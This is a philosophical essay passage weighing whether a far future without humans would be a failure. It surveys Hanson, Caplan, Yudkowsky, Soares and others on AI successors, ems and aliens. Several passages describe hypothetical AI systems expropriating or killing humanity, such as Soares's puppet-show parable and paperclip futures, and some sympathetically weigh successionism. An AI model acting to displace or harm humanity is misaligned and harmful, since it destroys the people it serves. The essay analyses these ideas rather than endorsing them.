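Caplan wrote on Econlib the next day that this was what he had feared. He said that treating imminent human extinction as a minor downside of progress made Hanson's other baffling moral views look sensible. Caplan was not at all worried that robots would wipe out mankind, but he thought it would be the worst thing that had ever happened, and that an infinite population of ems would not mitigate it. He was sure Hanson would be horrified to watch robots kill everyone he knew, and could not understand why Hanson saw no need to reconcile this horror with his optimism about the distant future.

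Hanson replied in the comments that 0.1 is a huge harm if the total value of the future is huge, which is true. If 5 points stood for a trillion good lives, 0.1 would stand for 20 billion, more than twice the number of people alive today. But Caplan could reply that he objects to the harm's relative size. On Hanson's scale, making everything else slightly more than 2% better would fully compensate for the loss of humanity.

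Caplan gave a reason for his third question in another Econlib post. He argued that even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance over one human year would be around 40%. A hundred generations would give roughly that figure, since 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ is about 0.39. Hanson answered that he had offered a reasonable hope of human survival, not a guarantee.

Much of the quarrel is about consciousness. Hanson says in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that Caplan does not think robots can be conscious. If they can't, the age of em without humans resembles the unconscious version of the second test future. Caplan had complained on Econlib that Hanson claimed to avoid the philosophy of mind while tacitly assuming that ems are as human as anyone else. Hanson accused Caplan of believing that only creatures made of many oxygen atoms could matter. But someone who doesn't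 care about oxygen might still doubt that ems are conscious, based on how brains work.

A person could share Caplan's horror without holding the human-survival view, and might change their mind if convinced that ems were conscious. A person could also accept the 4.9 and still reject the million-year future, because a new em has the memories and character of a particular human being and is about as close to us as a machine could be. Hanson goes further and counts whoever comes after the ems, since he gives the age of em a 5 partly because it offers a decent chance of continuing.

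### The hill and the rocks

The origins argument treats natural selection as a guide to what we should aim for. The philosopher Agnes Callard challenged this in *Purposes*, an episode of Minds Almost Meeting, the podcast she hosts with Hanson. She distinguishes motivations, which natural selection can give us, from purposes, which involve taking something to be good. If rocks lie on a hillside, the rounder ones roll to the bottom over time, so the shape of the hill explains which rocks end up there, but the hill had no goal. If the rocks became conscious and claimed that they had always been trying to reach the bottom, they would be wrong, because they had only rolled.

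Hanson replied that people, unlike hills, have goals, and that natural selection produced people. We should therefore expect their goals, and even their ideas of what is good, to be ones that helped their ancestors reproduce. This is a good reply about what people will want, but it does not show that they should want it. If you know that a shop trained its staff to recommend the most expensive sofa, you can predict their recommendation, but you have less reason to follow it.

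In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad apply evolutionary debunking arguments to AI. These arguments hold that natural selection shaped at least some of our values in a way that discredits them. If our ancestors would have come to favour their own offspring whether or not those offspring really mattered more, our feeling that descendants matter more is weak evidence that they do. A defender of Hanson could reply that debunking leaves us with nothing to value, and that we have to start somewhere. But if selection discredits our other values, it is hard to see why it should support the aim of winning at selection.

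People also don't behave as if they had this aim. *A lot of people want kids*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, points out that sperm banks have to pay donors and that most tyrants never tried to have thousands of children. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, suggests a reason in *Thou Art Godshatter*. The concept of natural selection is less than two centuries old, so evolution could not have made our ancestors pursue genetic success as such, and instead gave them many separate motives.

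Hanson can call these motives errors when they stop helping our descendants to succeed only if he assumes that success at selection is already our standard. His argument was supposed to persuade us to adopt that standard. We can also stop short of an extreme without knowing precisely where to stop, just as we know that a six-year-old is a child although no principle fixes the day on which a child becomes an adult.

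A reader of the origins post objected more simply that his values might be accidents of his biology and upbringing, but they were still his, and he could consistently apply them to distant futures. Hanson could fairly answer that someone judging a very strange world by such values sometimes reaches no conclusion, or several. But people can often reach one. Most can say that a world full of torture would be bad, even if they could not understand the torturers' politics.

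### Which lineage?

Tim Tyler, who blogs about memetics, the study of how culture evolves, agrees that AIs may be our "mind children". But in *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), he objects that Hanson muddles different kinds of inheritance. Machines are likely to inherit our memes, the bits of culture that people copy from one another, but not our DNA. Tyler asks which lineage Hanson means when he says that we should favour our descendants.

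Tyler says human beings are "menageries" with many independent lines of inheritance. People who object to machines replacing biological humans may be siding with one lineage in its competition with another, which would not be an evolutionary mistake. Tyler thinks the competition has already begun, since resources that people spend on learning and spreading ideas are not available for raising children. He blames this for falling birth rates. This explanation is bold, but his objection to Hanson does not depend on it.

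Tyler also says that Hanson's scheme would count excreted gut bacteria as descendants. Hanson could answer that the bacteria inherit very few of our features, so they rank near the bottom by his criteria. He could also defend his broad use of "descendant", since the concept is useful and he says clearly what he means by it. One of his readers complained that few evolutionary biologists would accept this usage, but writers can define their terms as they like.

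People love their biological descendants, and machines are descendants in a broad sense, but it does not follow that people have reason to love machines. Another reader made this point, saying that instinct and tradition have taught us to care about biological children but not about AIs. Hanson needs a reason for extending that care to machines, and inheritance alone is a weak one, since the pebbles inherit something too.

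None of this shows that the DNA lineage should win. DNA has no interests, so its disappearance is not bad for it. If we want human beings to survive, we need a better reason than loyalty to DNA.

### Rodents in space

Another reader tested the origins argument by imagining two futures in which our descendants survive for millions of years. In one, they have become small rodents that can no longer think and reason as people do. Aliens are fond of them, carry them all over the galaxy, and keep them from dying out. In the other, our descendants are intelligent, but there are far fewer of them, and the aliens confine them to Earth. The rodents do much better at natural selection, but the reader thought Hanson would prefer the intelligent descendants, as most people surely would.

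Hanson can reply that the rodents depend entirely on one species of alien, while he values descendants who can spread in a broad range of scenarios. Faggella reports in *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, an interview in his series on worthy successors, that Hanson warns humanity is losing the adaptive capacities that once made civilisations robust. Pampered rodents might lack them too.

But suppose the rodents no longer need the aliens, because they can hibernate through any disaster and thrive on almost any planet, while the intelligent descendants are always at some risk. Hanson could still prefer the intelligent ones because they inherit more features from us. That fits his ranking of descendants, but not his origins argument, in which features that do not help our descendants win are errors. If he gives weight to intelligence for its own sake, he has drawn one of the lines he said he could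 not justify.

The reader concluded that we care what our descendants are like, and that the remaining question is whether we want only intelligence or also traits such as honesty and kindness. This seems right, but it does not prove that the rodents' future is a failure, since their lives might be pleasant and a worse future can still be acceptable. If it is not a failure, though, the reason is probably that the rodents enjoy their lives, and having human ancestors adds little to that.

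Hanson himself allows that loyalty to descendants has limits. In Minds Almost Meeting's *Future Generations*, he imagines a family that has run a grocery for ten generations until the children decide to work in software. Disowning them might seem petty, but he suggests that you might reject children who became Nazis and stayed that way. He says many readers of *The Age of Em* thought the ems were beyond that limit, and some would have preferred everything to end. This suggests a more modest view, that descent gives us a reason not to reject our heirs merely for being strange, but doesn't oblige us to accept whatever they become.

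### Degrees of descent

The blogger Peter McCluskey thinks that both Hanson and the people who fear AI talk as if AIs must be either wholly our descendants or not our descendants at all. He accepts Hanson's broad sense of "genes" and cares how many of his own an AI carries. If developers give AIs whatever values are easiest to build in, he would not count them as descendants. If the AIs copy the culture of influential people, he would partly approve but worry that they contain too much of other people's values and too little of his.

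Hanson can agree with much of this, because his own ranking favours descendants who inherit more. He and McCluskey disagree mainly about how warmly we should regard an heir that inherits only a modest share. McCluskey's view also fits Parfit's assumption that weaker connections may deserve less weight, which weakens the appeal to descent in the million-year case.

Even in biological descent, you can descend from someone without inheriting any of their DNA. On average, you get 1/2ⁿ of your DNA from an ancestor *n* generations back along a single line. After twenty generations, or about 500 years, this is roughly one part in a million. DNA is inherited in long stretches, so most ancestors that remote have left you none. Seed Daily reports simulations in which everyone with European heritage descends from Charlemagne, although he contributed no identifiable DNA to people today.

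In *KEYNOTE James Hughes* (2019), the sociologist James Hughes argues that after a few centuries most genealogical connections are only statistically likely, and he finds this liberating. He thinks our duty to future generations is to be good stewards of civilisation, not to preserve a particular genome or set of values. You could owe that duty to people who were not descended from you.

### Whether they think of us as ancestors

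The writer John David Pressman adds a condition about the descendants' attitudes. He wants our descendants to carry on from human history, and repeats a remark he once heard that anything wanting him to think of it as his descendant had better think of him as its ancestor.

The condition has some appeal. Suppose two sets of machines inherit the same books and songs. One treats them as raw material, while the other thinks of the people who made them as ancestors and sees itself as continuing what they started. Many of us would feel closer to the second. Its attitude may also help other things survive, because people who care about their ancestors tend to preserve their records and sometimes take up their unfinished projects. And a being that can think of someone as an ancestor, rather than merely record the descent, probably has some idea of gratitude or of belonging to a history.

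But recognition cannot make something a descendant. The Romans believed they were descended from Trojan refugees, but that did not make it true. The aliens in the third test future might dig up our cities and adopt us as their forebears, but we would still have played no part in their existence. Being a descendant does not require recognition either. A child who never learns who her parents were is still their child, and we are descended from fish that lived hundreds of millions of years ago, even though most of us rarely think about them.

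Recognizing us as ancestors isn't enough to make a future good either. A paperclip-making AI could keep a perfect record of its human ancestry. If we also require an attitude such as gratitude or respect, we are asking for heirs with a certain kind of mind, and that kind of mind may be worth having whoever its ancestors were.

Pressman's condition makes most sense as a demand for reciprocity from beings who will live alongside us. If they want the loyalty we give our children, we can reasonably ask them to treat us as parents. In the million-year future, no humans are left for our heirs to treat well or badly. The heirs may have forgotten us without having wronged us, just as we have forgotten nearly everyone who lived in the Stone Age. That would be sad, but it would be an odd reason to call their whole world a failure.

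## Whether the future's worth depends on coming from us

Premise 3 is that the patterns our descendants carry on would be worth having. Even if that is true and life in the million-year future is good, someone who welcomes that future as a continuation of humanity still has to explain what makes it good, and both obvious explanations raise problems.

If a future is good only because of what it contains, such as friendships, discoveries and happy lives, then continuing humanity adds nothing to its value. In the third test future, aliens who have never heard of us settle on the empty Earth and live as well as our descendants would have, so on this view their future is just as good.

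They might instead say the future is good because it continues us. But the machines in the paperclip future also continue us, since they got their engineering and persistence from us, and hardly anyone would welcome a universe of paperclips for that reason.

### If only the contents count

A person who cares only about what the future contains can still accept the million-year verdict, because a future full of good lives is not a failure, wherever those lives came from. But they have to give up the idea that it matters whether the future continues us.

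This position fits an impartial ethics well. *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?* argues that if our moral concern extends to cows, chickens, octopuses and shrimp, it is hard to justify excluding advanced aliens without "planetism", a prejudice in favour of one's own planet. Humans might produce more value from the same energy than other species do, but given how little data we have, the essay's best guess is that we are close to average. A comment under *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI* similarly argues that if you value something only because humans value it, an impartial version of your view would also value what aliens value. That goes too far if some aliens value cruelty, but a good life does not seem to count for less because it started on another planet.

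If only the future's contents matter, leaving a worthless successor can, oddly, be worse than leaving none. Suppose, with invented numbers, that our descendants would fill a region of space with lives worth 100 units in total, and that if we died out, there would be a 90% chance of aliens filling it equally well. The loss from our dying out would then be 10 units on average. But if we first released machines that turned the region into paperclips and kept the aliens out, the loss would be all 100 units, ten times as much. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* considers a similar shift in priorities, in which people who give great weight to the far future would worry less about extinction and more about what sort of civilisation humanity would spread.

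### Continuing what is already good

A defender of the pattern-continuation view can reply that continuation matters only for patterns that are already worth having. People often think this way about families. A woman may want her grandmother's songs to live on and be glad that her grandmother's feud with the neighbours did not. On this view, inheriting our persistence does not make the paperclip machines any more valuable. But if the patterns must already be good, we still need to know what their descent from us adds.

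Ancestry might be evidence of how good a being's life is. If all we know about some distant beings is that their ancestors loved music and looked after their children, we have a little more reason to expect good things of them than of a random set of beings. But once we know that they live as well as our heirs would have, we can learn nothing more from their ancestry about how good their lives are.

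Descent might also have instrumental value, as the means by which good things last. Children learn jokes from people who tell them, and if no one passed them on, most of our jokes would never arise again. How much descent matters would then depend on how hard it is for good lives to arise without it.

Descent from humanity might make a good future better. *Why I am not a successionist* defends something like this view against successionism, the view that AI should take over from humanity. It contrasts our evolution from chimps with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat. The llamas become very clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps, and take over the planet. The essay favours a future in which our actual descendants spread across the planets, even if they did so more slowly and produced less total value than an AI successor would.

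The sterilisation may explain much of our reaction to the llamas. If the chimps had died out from a disease and the llamas had become wise a million years later, the story would be much less disturbing. Some people would still prefer the chimps to have had descendants, and that preference is better evidence that descent has value in itself than our reaction to the original story. But machines trained on human culture inherit far more from us than the llamas inherit from the chimps, so the preference may not count against them.

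In a discussion of Yudkowsky's work, one commenter tested the preference for a future that comes from us against a series of possible futures. In one, humanity lasts for millions of years with little change. In another, it gradually evolves but keeps something like our values. Then its descendants upload themselves into computers and later return to physical bodies built with newly invented genetic material instead of DNA. The commenter cared no less about them once the biological line had broken. If descent still mattered, he thought, it could only be in a broad causal sense. He was little inclined to give that much weight, but he saw no way to argue anyone out of doing so.

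Another participant in the discussion valued these futures less the further they moved from his present values. His test was whether he could live in a given future and enjoy it. That test measures resemblance, so unrelated aliens could pass it if they were enough like us.

If descent from us adds value, it probably does so in proportion to the worth of what the future contains. Let *C* be that worth and *d* the extra share that descent contributes, so the total is *C*(1 + *d*). If *C* is 100 and *d* is 10%, a good future with our heirs is worth 110, the same future with aliens is worth 100, and a future of paperclips is worth nothing whoever makes them. A fixed bonus of 10 would instead give the paperclip future some value just because our machines made it. The formula also implies that when *C* is negative, as in a future of torture, the future is slightly worse if the torturers and victims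 are our heirs than if they are aliens. That may be right, since people are often more ashamed of a relative's crimes than of a stranger's.

On these numbers, though, descent rarely decides whether a future is a failure, because it does so only if the standard lies between 100 and 110. To make descent decisive more often, a defender would have to say that the aliens' good lives are worth only a small fraction of our heirs' equally good lives, which would be hard to justify to the aliens.

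### Why Yudkowsky thinks value is fragile

Descent could still be very important as a means to a valuable future. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit reliably and in detail from human morals and metamorals. Metamorals are roughly the standards people use to revise their morals, as when they came to see that slavery was wrong.

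Yudkowsky says he would be happy with a galactic civilisation of beings who look nothing like him, whose pleasures he could not begin to share, and whose life stories he could never understand, so he does not require the future to stay human. He expects such a civilisation if things go well. If the chain of inheritance from human values breaks, he expects a dull and pointless future whose loss nobody would mourn.

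Yudkowsky gives three examples of minds that have almost all of our values but lack one. A mind without boredom might replay one superb experience forever. Another might enjoy the feelings of making discoveries, finding love and helping friends, but not care whether any of these things happened. A third, which did not value experience, might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky is not sure such a mind is possible. He thinks losing any one of these three values would ruin the whole future, but he does not claim this about every value we have.

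Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind need not share the human desire for some novelty for its own sake, which he regards as an accident of how we evolved. He draws on a common problem in AI, which is how to divide effort between exploring new options and using the best one found so far. Someone new to a city, for example, might try a few restaurants and then mostly go back to their favourite. He thinks most efficient minds would treat everything this way, exploring only while it was worthwhile and then repeating the best option over and over.

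A mind whose standard recommends endless repetition would not find it pointless, however clever the mind was, because it would need a different standard to reach that judgment. Yudkowsky adds that valuable things appear because something that values them acts to create them. If nothing in the universe values love or discovery, nothing will work to create them or to restore the desire for them.

The examples show persuasively how easily a future could disappoint us, but not all of them show that it would be worthless. The mind that replays one experience never gets tired of it, so nobody in that future is bored, even if we would be bored watching. If an hour of great happiness is worth something, we need a reason to think that the billionth such hour is worth nothing. One possible reason is that repetition adds less each time. If every replay is worth half as much as the one before, the total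 stays below twice the value of the first, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … approaches 2. If each happy hour counts equally, the total instead keeps growing by the same amount with every replay.

The argument also relies on Yudkowsky's claim that the standard we would need for improving on human morals exists in our brains "and our brains alone". The claim would be false if aliens had similar standards, and we don't know whether any do.

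### The trouble with his aliens

One commenter thought Yudkowsky's own fiction contradicted the essay. In one of his stories, humans meet two alien species, one of which eats its own children. Neither species inherited its morals from humans, yet the humans want to save the children and do not treat the aliens like heaps of pebbles.

Another reader replied that fiction is not evidence, and that the aliens stood for disagreements among humans. The commenter agreed that fiction is not evidence but said the story only helped to point out a real problem. He valued an octopus's life much less than a human life but more than a tiny paperclip, and natural selection will often produce animals that feel something like pleasure and pain. If value depends on being like us, it is also hard to say where among our ancestors it disappears, whether *Homo erectus* mattered, and whether chimpanzees do.

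A third commenter separated two questions that the dispute had treated as one: whether aliens have a welfare we should care about, and whether they share our values. The children in the story matter because being eaten is terrible for them. That doesn't make a future ruled by their parents good, and most of us would call it bad. So the story does not show that a future without human inheritance can be worth having. It does suggest that beings can have good or bad lives without inheriting anything from us, and if some of them have good lives, Yudkowsky's thesis is too strong.

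The discussion then turned to a civilisation of intelligent octopuses that arises after we die out and produces art, music and science. One participant said it would contain nothing of value, because no humans would be around to value it. The third commenter disagreed, and said he would pay something to flip a switch that let the octopuses exist instead of leaving Earth without any advanced civilisation. His position is easier to defend. Torturing an octopus after the last human had died would still be bad for the octopus, and if its pain can matter without humans around, it is hard to see why its pleasures could not.

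### Soares on minds unlike ours

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, shares many of Yudkowsky's views but is more hopeful about aliens. In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, written with Rob Bensinger's help, Soares says that the best possible future would probably look "unrecognizably alien". He wants people to build and befriend conscious minds made of silicon, and he wants our descendants to have goals that would astonish him. He calls these hopes cosmopolitan, meaning they include the good of minds very different from his own.

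Soares denies that all intelligent minds will be cosmopolitan. In his parable, space-faring humans meet the servants of an alien ant queen. The ants explain that they would love to kill the humans and take their resources, but the humans are too powerful, so they propose trade instead. The humans ask whether every conscious being naturally cares about every other, and the ants reply that this is just something humans do. A human can care about the ant queen, but that doesn't mean she will care about humans. Similarly, a citizen can object to nationalism even if other countries don't.

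Soares also rejects the idea that complex values would be enough. In another parable, an AI with complex goals kills everyone and fills the galaxies with puppet shows. No two puppets say the same thing, but nobody watches, and the AI feels nothing. The shows have plenty of patterns and are much more varied than a salt crystal, but he calls the result bleak and desolate.

Bensinger asked Soares how well different groups would shape the part of the universe we could reach. Soares gave odds that he called rough and off-the-cuff, and the table converts them into percentages. "Pretty good" means at least as good as filling that region with lives like that of a typical, fairly happy person in 2022. "Meh" means worse than that, but no worse than leaving the region empty.

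| Who shapes the future | Pretty good or better | Meh, with much consciousness | Meh, with little or none | Worse than empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans who never build superintelligent AI and never meet a stronger rival | 85% | 7% | 7% | 1% |
| Random aliens who control their own superintelligent AI | 46% | 22% | 27% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI that humans failed to align with what they ideally want | about 0% | 10% | 90% | about 0% |

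The random aliens inherit nothing from us, but Soares gives them nearly an even chance of producing a pretty good future. If he is right, a future doesn't have to come from us to be worthwhile. He could still agree with Yudkowsky that such a future would contain little of the value it might have had, since he suspects that even humans without superintelligent AI would do far better than aliens. But a future can fall far short of the best one and still contain an enormous number of happy lives.

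The machines in the last row are our descendants in Hanson's broad sense, yet Soares rates their future lowest. He expects aliens to share more of our values because natural selection, or something like it, shaped them too. Similar histories may therefore make two species more alike than a direct causal link does. This is a problem for anyone who wants descent to be the main way of passing on what is good.

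The low rating for machines depends on the disputed claim that they would inherit little from us. Pressman, who wants descendants to think of us as ancestors, argues that AI systems trained on data about the same world learn similar ways of representing it. He also thinks that useful AI agents will need some way to avoid getting stuck in loops, and gives about a 90% chance that they will get bored in a way we could value. But a program can stop repeating itself without wanting anything new, just as a thermostat keeps a room warm without disliking the cold. Pressman allows that we would not value some forms of boredom.

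### What has to be there

Pressman reports that Yudkowsky, in an interview with Faggella, said a good future would need conscious beings who care about each other and are having fun. *Value is Fragile* lists more requirements. The beings should learn, discover and choose freely, and they should have enjoyable experiences that do not simply repeat and that are about more than the feelings themselves.

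Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a different list in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). He hopes that any successors would be conscious, would clearly be distinct individuals, and would have art, science, philosophy and curiosity. Even a paperclip machine would study physics, because physics helps it make paperclips. But music may be a side effect of how human brains work, and he worries that designers who pushed hard for one goal would leave such things out. He doubts that people could avoid the problem by merging with AI, and uses chess as an example. For about ten years after a computer beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, teams of humans and chess programs could beat programs alone, but now the human adds nothing.

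Alexander's last condition is that the successors should not take over by force. He imagines an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious individuals with hopes and dreams, and they are more advanced than we are. He thinks we should still fight them if we can, because people have rights to life, liberty and property. This condition concerns how humanity ends, and all four test futures meet it because the last humans die peacefully.

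In an essay on LessWrong, a critic of successionism argues that we should be much more suspicious of short definitions of value. If complexity is what matters, random noise may be as valuable as anything can be. If entropy is what matters, a thin cloud of gas does best. The critic imagines a man who offers to replace a forest with plastic plants and drones that would be greener and have more birdsong. He keeps asking what you like about real plants, and promises more of whatever you mention. The critic's point is that you can lose something important even if you can't define it.

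A commenter agreed that a plastic forest would be worse, but described a better one, with climbable trees as big as redwoods, some bearing peaches, and fireflies and glowing mushrooms to light the paths at night. He would gladly replace some poorer forests with it, though not all, because he also values variety. This is a good answer to the view that every replacement must be a loss. But he could recognise the better forest only because he already knew what he liked about forests, and we have no such description of the million-year future.

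The critic offers no list but says the universe has moral value because humans, and probably animals, feel things that are good or bad. The table shows this as a minimum condition.

| Test future | Yudkowsky's short list | Alexander's conditions | The critic's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually altered humans | Passes if they have fun and care about each other | Passes if art and curiosity last | Passes if they still feel things |
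| Conscious machines raised on our culture | Passes if they have fun and care about each other | Passes if they are distinct individuals and still make art | Doubtful, as no organic life remains |
| Unconscious machines raised on our culture | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Unrelated aliens with good lives | Passes if they care about each other | Passes if they are distinct individuals with art and curiosity | Probably passes |
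| Paperclip makers | Fails unless they are conscious, caring and having fun | Fails, as they have no art or philosophy | Fails if they feel nothing |

None of these conditions requires the beings to come from us, so the unrelated aliens can meet all of them. Yudkowsky thinks inheritance is how we get a good future, but he leaves it out when he lists what a good future contains. In practice, then, these writers judge a future by what it contains.

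The altered humans are supposed to have nothing identifiable in common with us, but if they have fun and care about each other, they share those traits with us. Whether those traits count as something in common depends on how specifically we describe them.

The paperclip makers are the hardest case. Suppose they are conscious, love their work, and look after any colleague who breaks down. What they make is still worthless, but their lives meet Yudkowsky's short list. They would fail his longer list if their days were all alike and they never learned anything. We might feel sorry for them or think they were wasting their time, but it would be hard to say their friendships were worth nothing. So a future can be worth having because of the lives in it, even if nobody could value anything made there. The version that clearly fails premise 3 is one in which nobody has a good life either.

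### A future that nobody experiences

The unconscious machines fail every test in the table, although they inherit our books, songs and arguments. Alexander says that if consciousness disappeared forever, that might be a total loss. He hopes that anything clever enough to replace us would have to be conscious, but fears that only a few kinds of useful information processing are. In *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, an interview from Faggella's series at The Trajectory, the astrophysicist Martin Rees makes consciousness the condition for giving way to artificial minds.

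Soares uses a thought experiment to show why intelligence might not bring consciousness. In it, a time machine tries a random series of actions and, unless the world fills with paperclips, resets time and tries another. In the history that remains, factories and defences appear just as they would if a brilliant planner had arranged them, but the machine has not planned or thought about anything. Nobody could build this machine, so we can learn little from it about the minds that people or evolution will produce. But the example does show that extremely effective action is possible in principle without anyone having an experience. Soares puts the odds that many advanced alien species are conscious at only one to two or one to three, and thinks there is about a one in four chance that his understanding of the subject contains a huge mistake.

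There is a good argument that consciousness can make a future matter. The philosopher Andrew Y. Lee argues in *Metaethical Experientialism* that anyone who knows what extreme pain feels like is in a position to know that it is bad. If something similar is true of joy, we can know that a future with joy contains something good without knowing who feels it or where they came from. But this does not prove that only consciousness matters, since an unconscious world might have some other kind of worth, such as beauty or knowledge.

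Soares thinks that people might, on reflection, prefer a universe with unconscious evolved creatures to an empty one, especially if the creatures had a strange culture, an amazing history and fascinating things to say. It is not obvious how this fits with his low opinion of the puppet shows, which also have no audience. Perhaps the creatures' history and culture make the difference. But he also suspects that much of the value of alien civilisations would come from their dealings with us. Conversation usually needs someone to find it fascinating, and no humans are left to do so in the million-year future.

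One way to test the idea is to imagine a dead planet where unconscious machines could give a different concert every evening for a million years, with nobody ever hearing the music. You can start the concerts by pressing a button, but this will briefly hurt one conscious animal elsewhere. If the concerts have any real worth, a million years of them should outweigh a small pain. Some people might press the button, perhaps the same people who think an unread poem is worth something, but it is hard to say who or what would be better off. Anyone who would refuse should conclude that premise 3 is false of the unconscious machines in the second test future, however faithfully they play our songs.

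## Whether humanity is valuable for its own sake

Suppose the heirs in the year one million are conscious and live well, so that premise 3 is true of them. Premise 4, that humanity has no further value whose loss would make the future a failure, might still be false. Many people think humanity does have such value, some because they are human and care about their own kind. The objection also has an impartial version, in which humanity is valuable for its own sake, and even a visitor from another galaxy with no ties to us would have a reason to want us to survive.

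### Frick's argument

The philosopher Johann Frick defends the impartial version in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017). His argument has four steps:

1. Humanity has final value.
2. Responding properly to a thing's final value includes being disposed to preserve it.
3. So we have a reason to see that humanity survives.
4. Humanity survives only if new people keep replacing those who die, so each generation has a reason to see that another follows it.

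Frick compares humanity with wonders of nature, great works of art and cultures. In a passage that Finneron-Burns quotes, he says humanity is special because people can use complex language, think rationally and respond to moral reasons. He also cites their ability to make and appreciate art, music and science, and their sense of history.

The second step is plausible in most cases. If a man says he loves an old church for its own sake but sees no reason to stop builders from knocking it down, we doubt that he loves it. But Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, points out that we have no reason to preserve a sandcastle or a chalk drawing on a pavement for as long as possible, even if we value it. Some good things are supposed to end, and someone might think humanity is one of them, like a piece of music, which is no better for going on forever. But a composer decides where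 a piece of music ends, and nobody has decided where humanity should. The comparison at least needs an account of what humanity's proper end would be.

The reason in step 3 can be outweighed. Frick says it presumably would be, or would not apply at all, if the people who came next had lives not worth living. He thinks humanity's value gives us a reason to keep it flourishing, and he does not want it to go on "grimly" no matter what.

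This is different from wanting as many happy lives as possible. Consider three futures, in all of which everyone is equally happy.

| Future | Generations | People in each | Total lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and crowded | 10 | 10 billion | 100 billion |
| Long and sparse | 100 | 1 billion | 100 billion |
| Short and very crowded | 10 | 12 billion | 120 billion |

A person who cares only about the number of happy lives will be indifferent between the first two futures and will prefer the third. Frick has a reason to prefer the long and sparse future, because humanity lasts ten times longer in it. He wants to explain why we should prolong humanity without implying that we should make it more numerous.

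The difference matters for premise 4. If only the number of happy lives counts, happy machines can make up for missing humans. On Frick's view, humanity's disappearance could be a loss however many happy machines there are.

### Keeping what already exists

Frick's argument needs a further claim to rule out replacement, because a person might agree that humanity has final value but think that something equally valuable could replace it without loss. In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) gave a possible reason to reject this view. He defended a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable, even when we could replace it with something of greater value.

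Cohen noticed that "cherish" works differently from "value". You can sensibly say that you will value your car until something better comes along. But you cannot decide to cherish something only until then, because someone with that attitude is not cherishing it, even though you may correctly predict that you will stop cherishing it when something better turns up. A gallery director who happily swaps a Tintoretto for a slightly better Picasso treats the Tintoretto as a mere container for beauty.

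Cohen argues that anything valuable for its own sake is worth cherishing, and that we do not regard a thing as worth cherishing if its destruction gives us nothing to regret. Someone who cares only about value can regret a net loss of value, and so can regret that nobody replaced the Tintoretto, but they have nothing left to regret once the Picasso replaces it.

Applied to humanity, this directly challenges the pattern-continuation view. A person who welcomes any successor that thinks and loves at least as well as we do treats humanity as the gallery director treats her Tintoretto. On Cohen's view, a better successor would add value to the world without restoring what was lost with humanity.

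According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, Cohen did not think this bias was absolute, so a large enough gain could justify a replacement. His view therefore gives us a reason to regret the end of humanity even if our heirs are slightly better than we are, but they could be so much better that we should accept the loss.

Nebel agrees with Cohen that we should care about valuable things themselves, not only their value, but doubts that this rules out replacement. Suppose you own one of Princess Diana's dresses and value it because it was hers. You lose it but get another of her dresses, which is valuable in the same way and to the same degree. It is not obvious that you have much more to regret than if you had lost one ten-dollar bill and found another, even though you never valued the dress merely as a means.

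Nebel proposes a different reason for preserving things. If something is worth caring about for its own sake, we should want things to go well for it, and it is often better for it to keep existing. This reason applies well to people. If you kill a man and create a happier one, the second man's good life does not make up for what you took from the first, because it is not good for the man you killed.

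It is less clear that things can go well or badly for humanity, as opposed to individual humans. Nebel describes a narrow view on which things can go well or badly only for people and other sentient beings. The last humans in the test futures die peacefully after long lives, so on that view the end of humanity may not be bad for anyone. Nebel prefers a broader view, on which things can also go well for ecosystems, sculptures and friendships, and a friendship is better off if it lasts. If that is right, humanity might be better off if it lasts too. But when we think a friendship would be better off if it continued, we may be thinking about what is good for the friends.

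Cohen's principle also has an awkward consequence for the distant future, because it favours whatever exists at the time. Nebel imagines that scholars have a fake second book of Aristotle's *Poetics*, written by the medieval philosopher Averroes, and can recover the real one only by destroying the fake. He thinks they would have a reason to recover the original. But Cohen's principle, as Nebel states it, supports only keeping the fake, because that is the book that exists. Similarly, suppose that our heirs in the year one million find some frozen human embryos and could bring humanity back, but only by dismantling much of their own civilisation. Although the principle supports preserving humanity now, it would then support preserving the civilisation that had replaced us.

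Some people will suspect that this is just a bias towards the status quo. If the machines had come first and someone had proposed replacing them with humans, Cohen would have defended the machines. He could admit this, since he never claimed that existing things are better than their replacements. But then his principle cannot show that a world with humans is better than a world with heirs, only that those who have a world with humans should be reluctant to exchange it.

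### Rhinos and jazz

Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that from an impersonal point of view it does not matter when humanity ends, though he allows that people can reasonably care about it for local and personal reasons. One of his objections to the impersonal concern is that if having rhinos for another thousand years makes the world better, it is unclear why having more of them at once would not also make it better. Yet few people who want to save the rhino want to fill the savannah with as many as it can feed.

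Frick replies that we can cherish, protect, respect or savour something without wanting more instances of it. A woman who cherishes her son need not want as many sons as possible.

Finneron-Burns finds a problem with this reply. There can be more humans but not more instances of humanity, at least if humanity is all humans taken together, so the reply seems to be about the value of humans. But if valuing humans does not commit us to making more of them, we can value them properly and still let humanity die out, since humanity lasts only if new humans replace those who die. Frick has told her that he does not intend this conclusion.

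Finneron-Burns suggests that humanity is like a forest. Someone who wants to keep a forest has to want new trees, since the old ones will die, but doesn't have to want another forest. This seems to give Frick a better answer to Lenman than his own. Someone who values humanity can want each generation to have children without wanting the population to grow, just as someone who loves a forest doesn't need to want the trees packed as tightly as possible. She adds that it is unclear how many trees make a forest or how many humans make humanity. That is true, but the million-year case has no humans at all, so we don't need to know the number.

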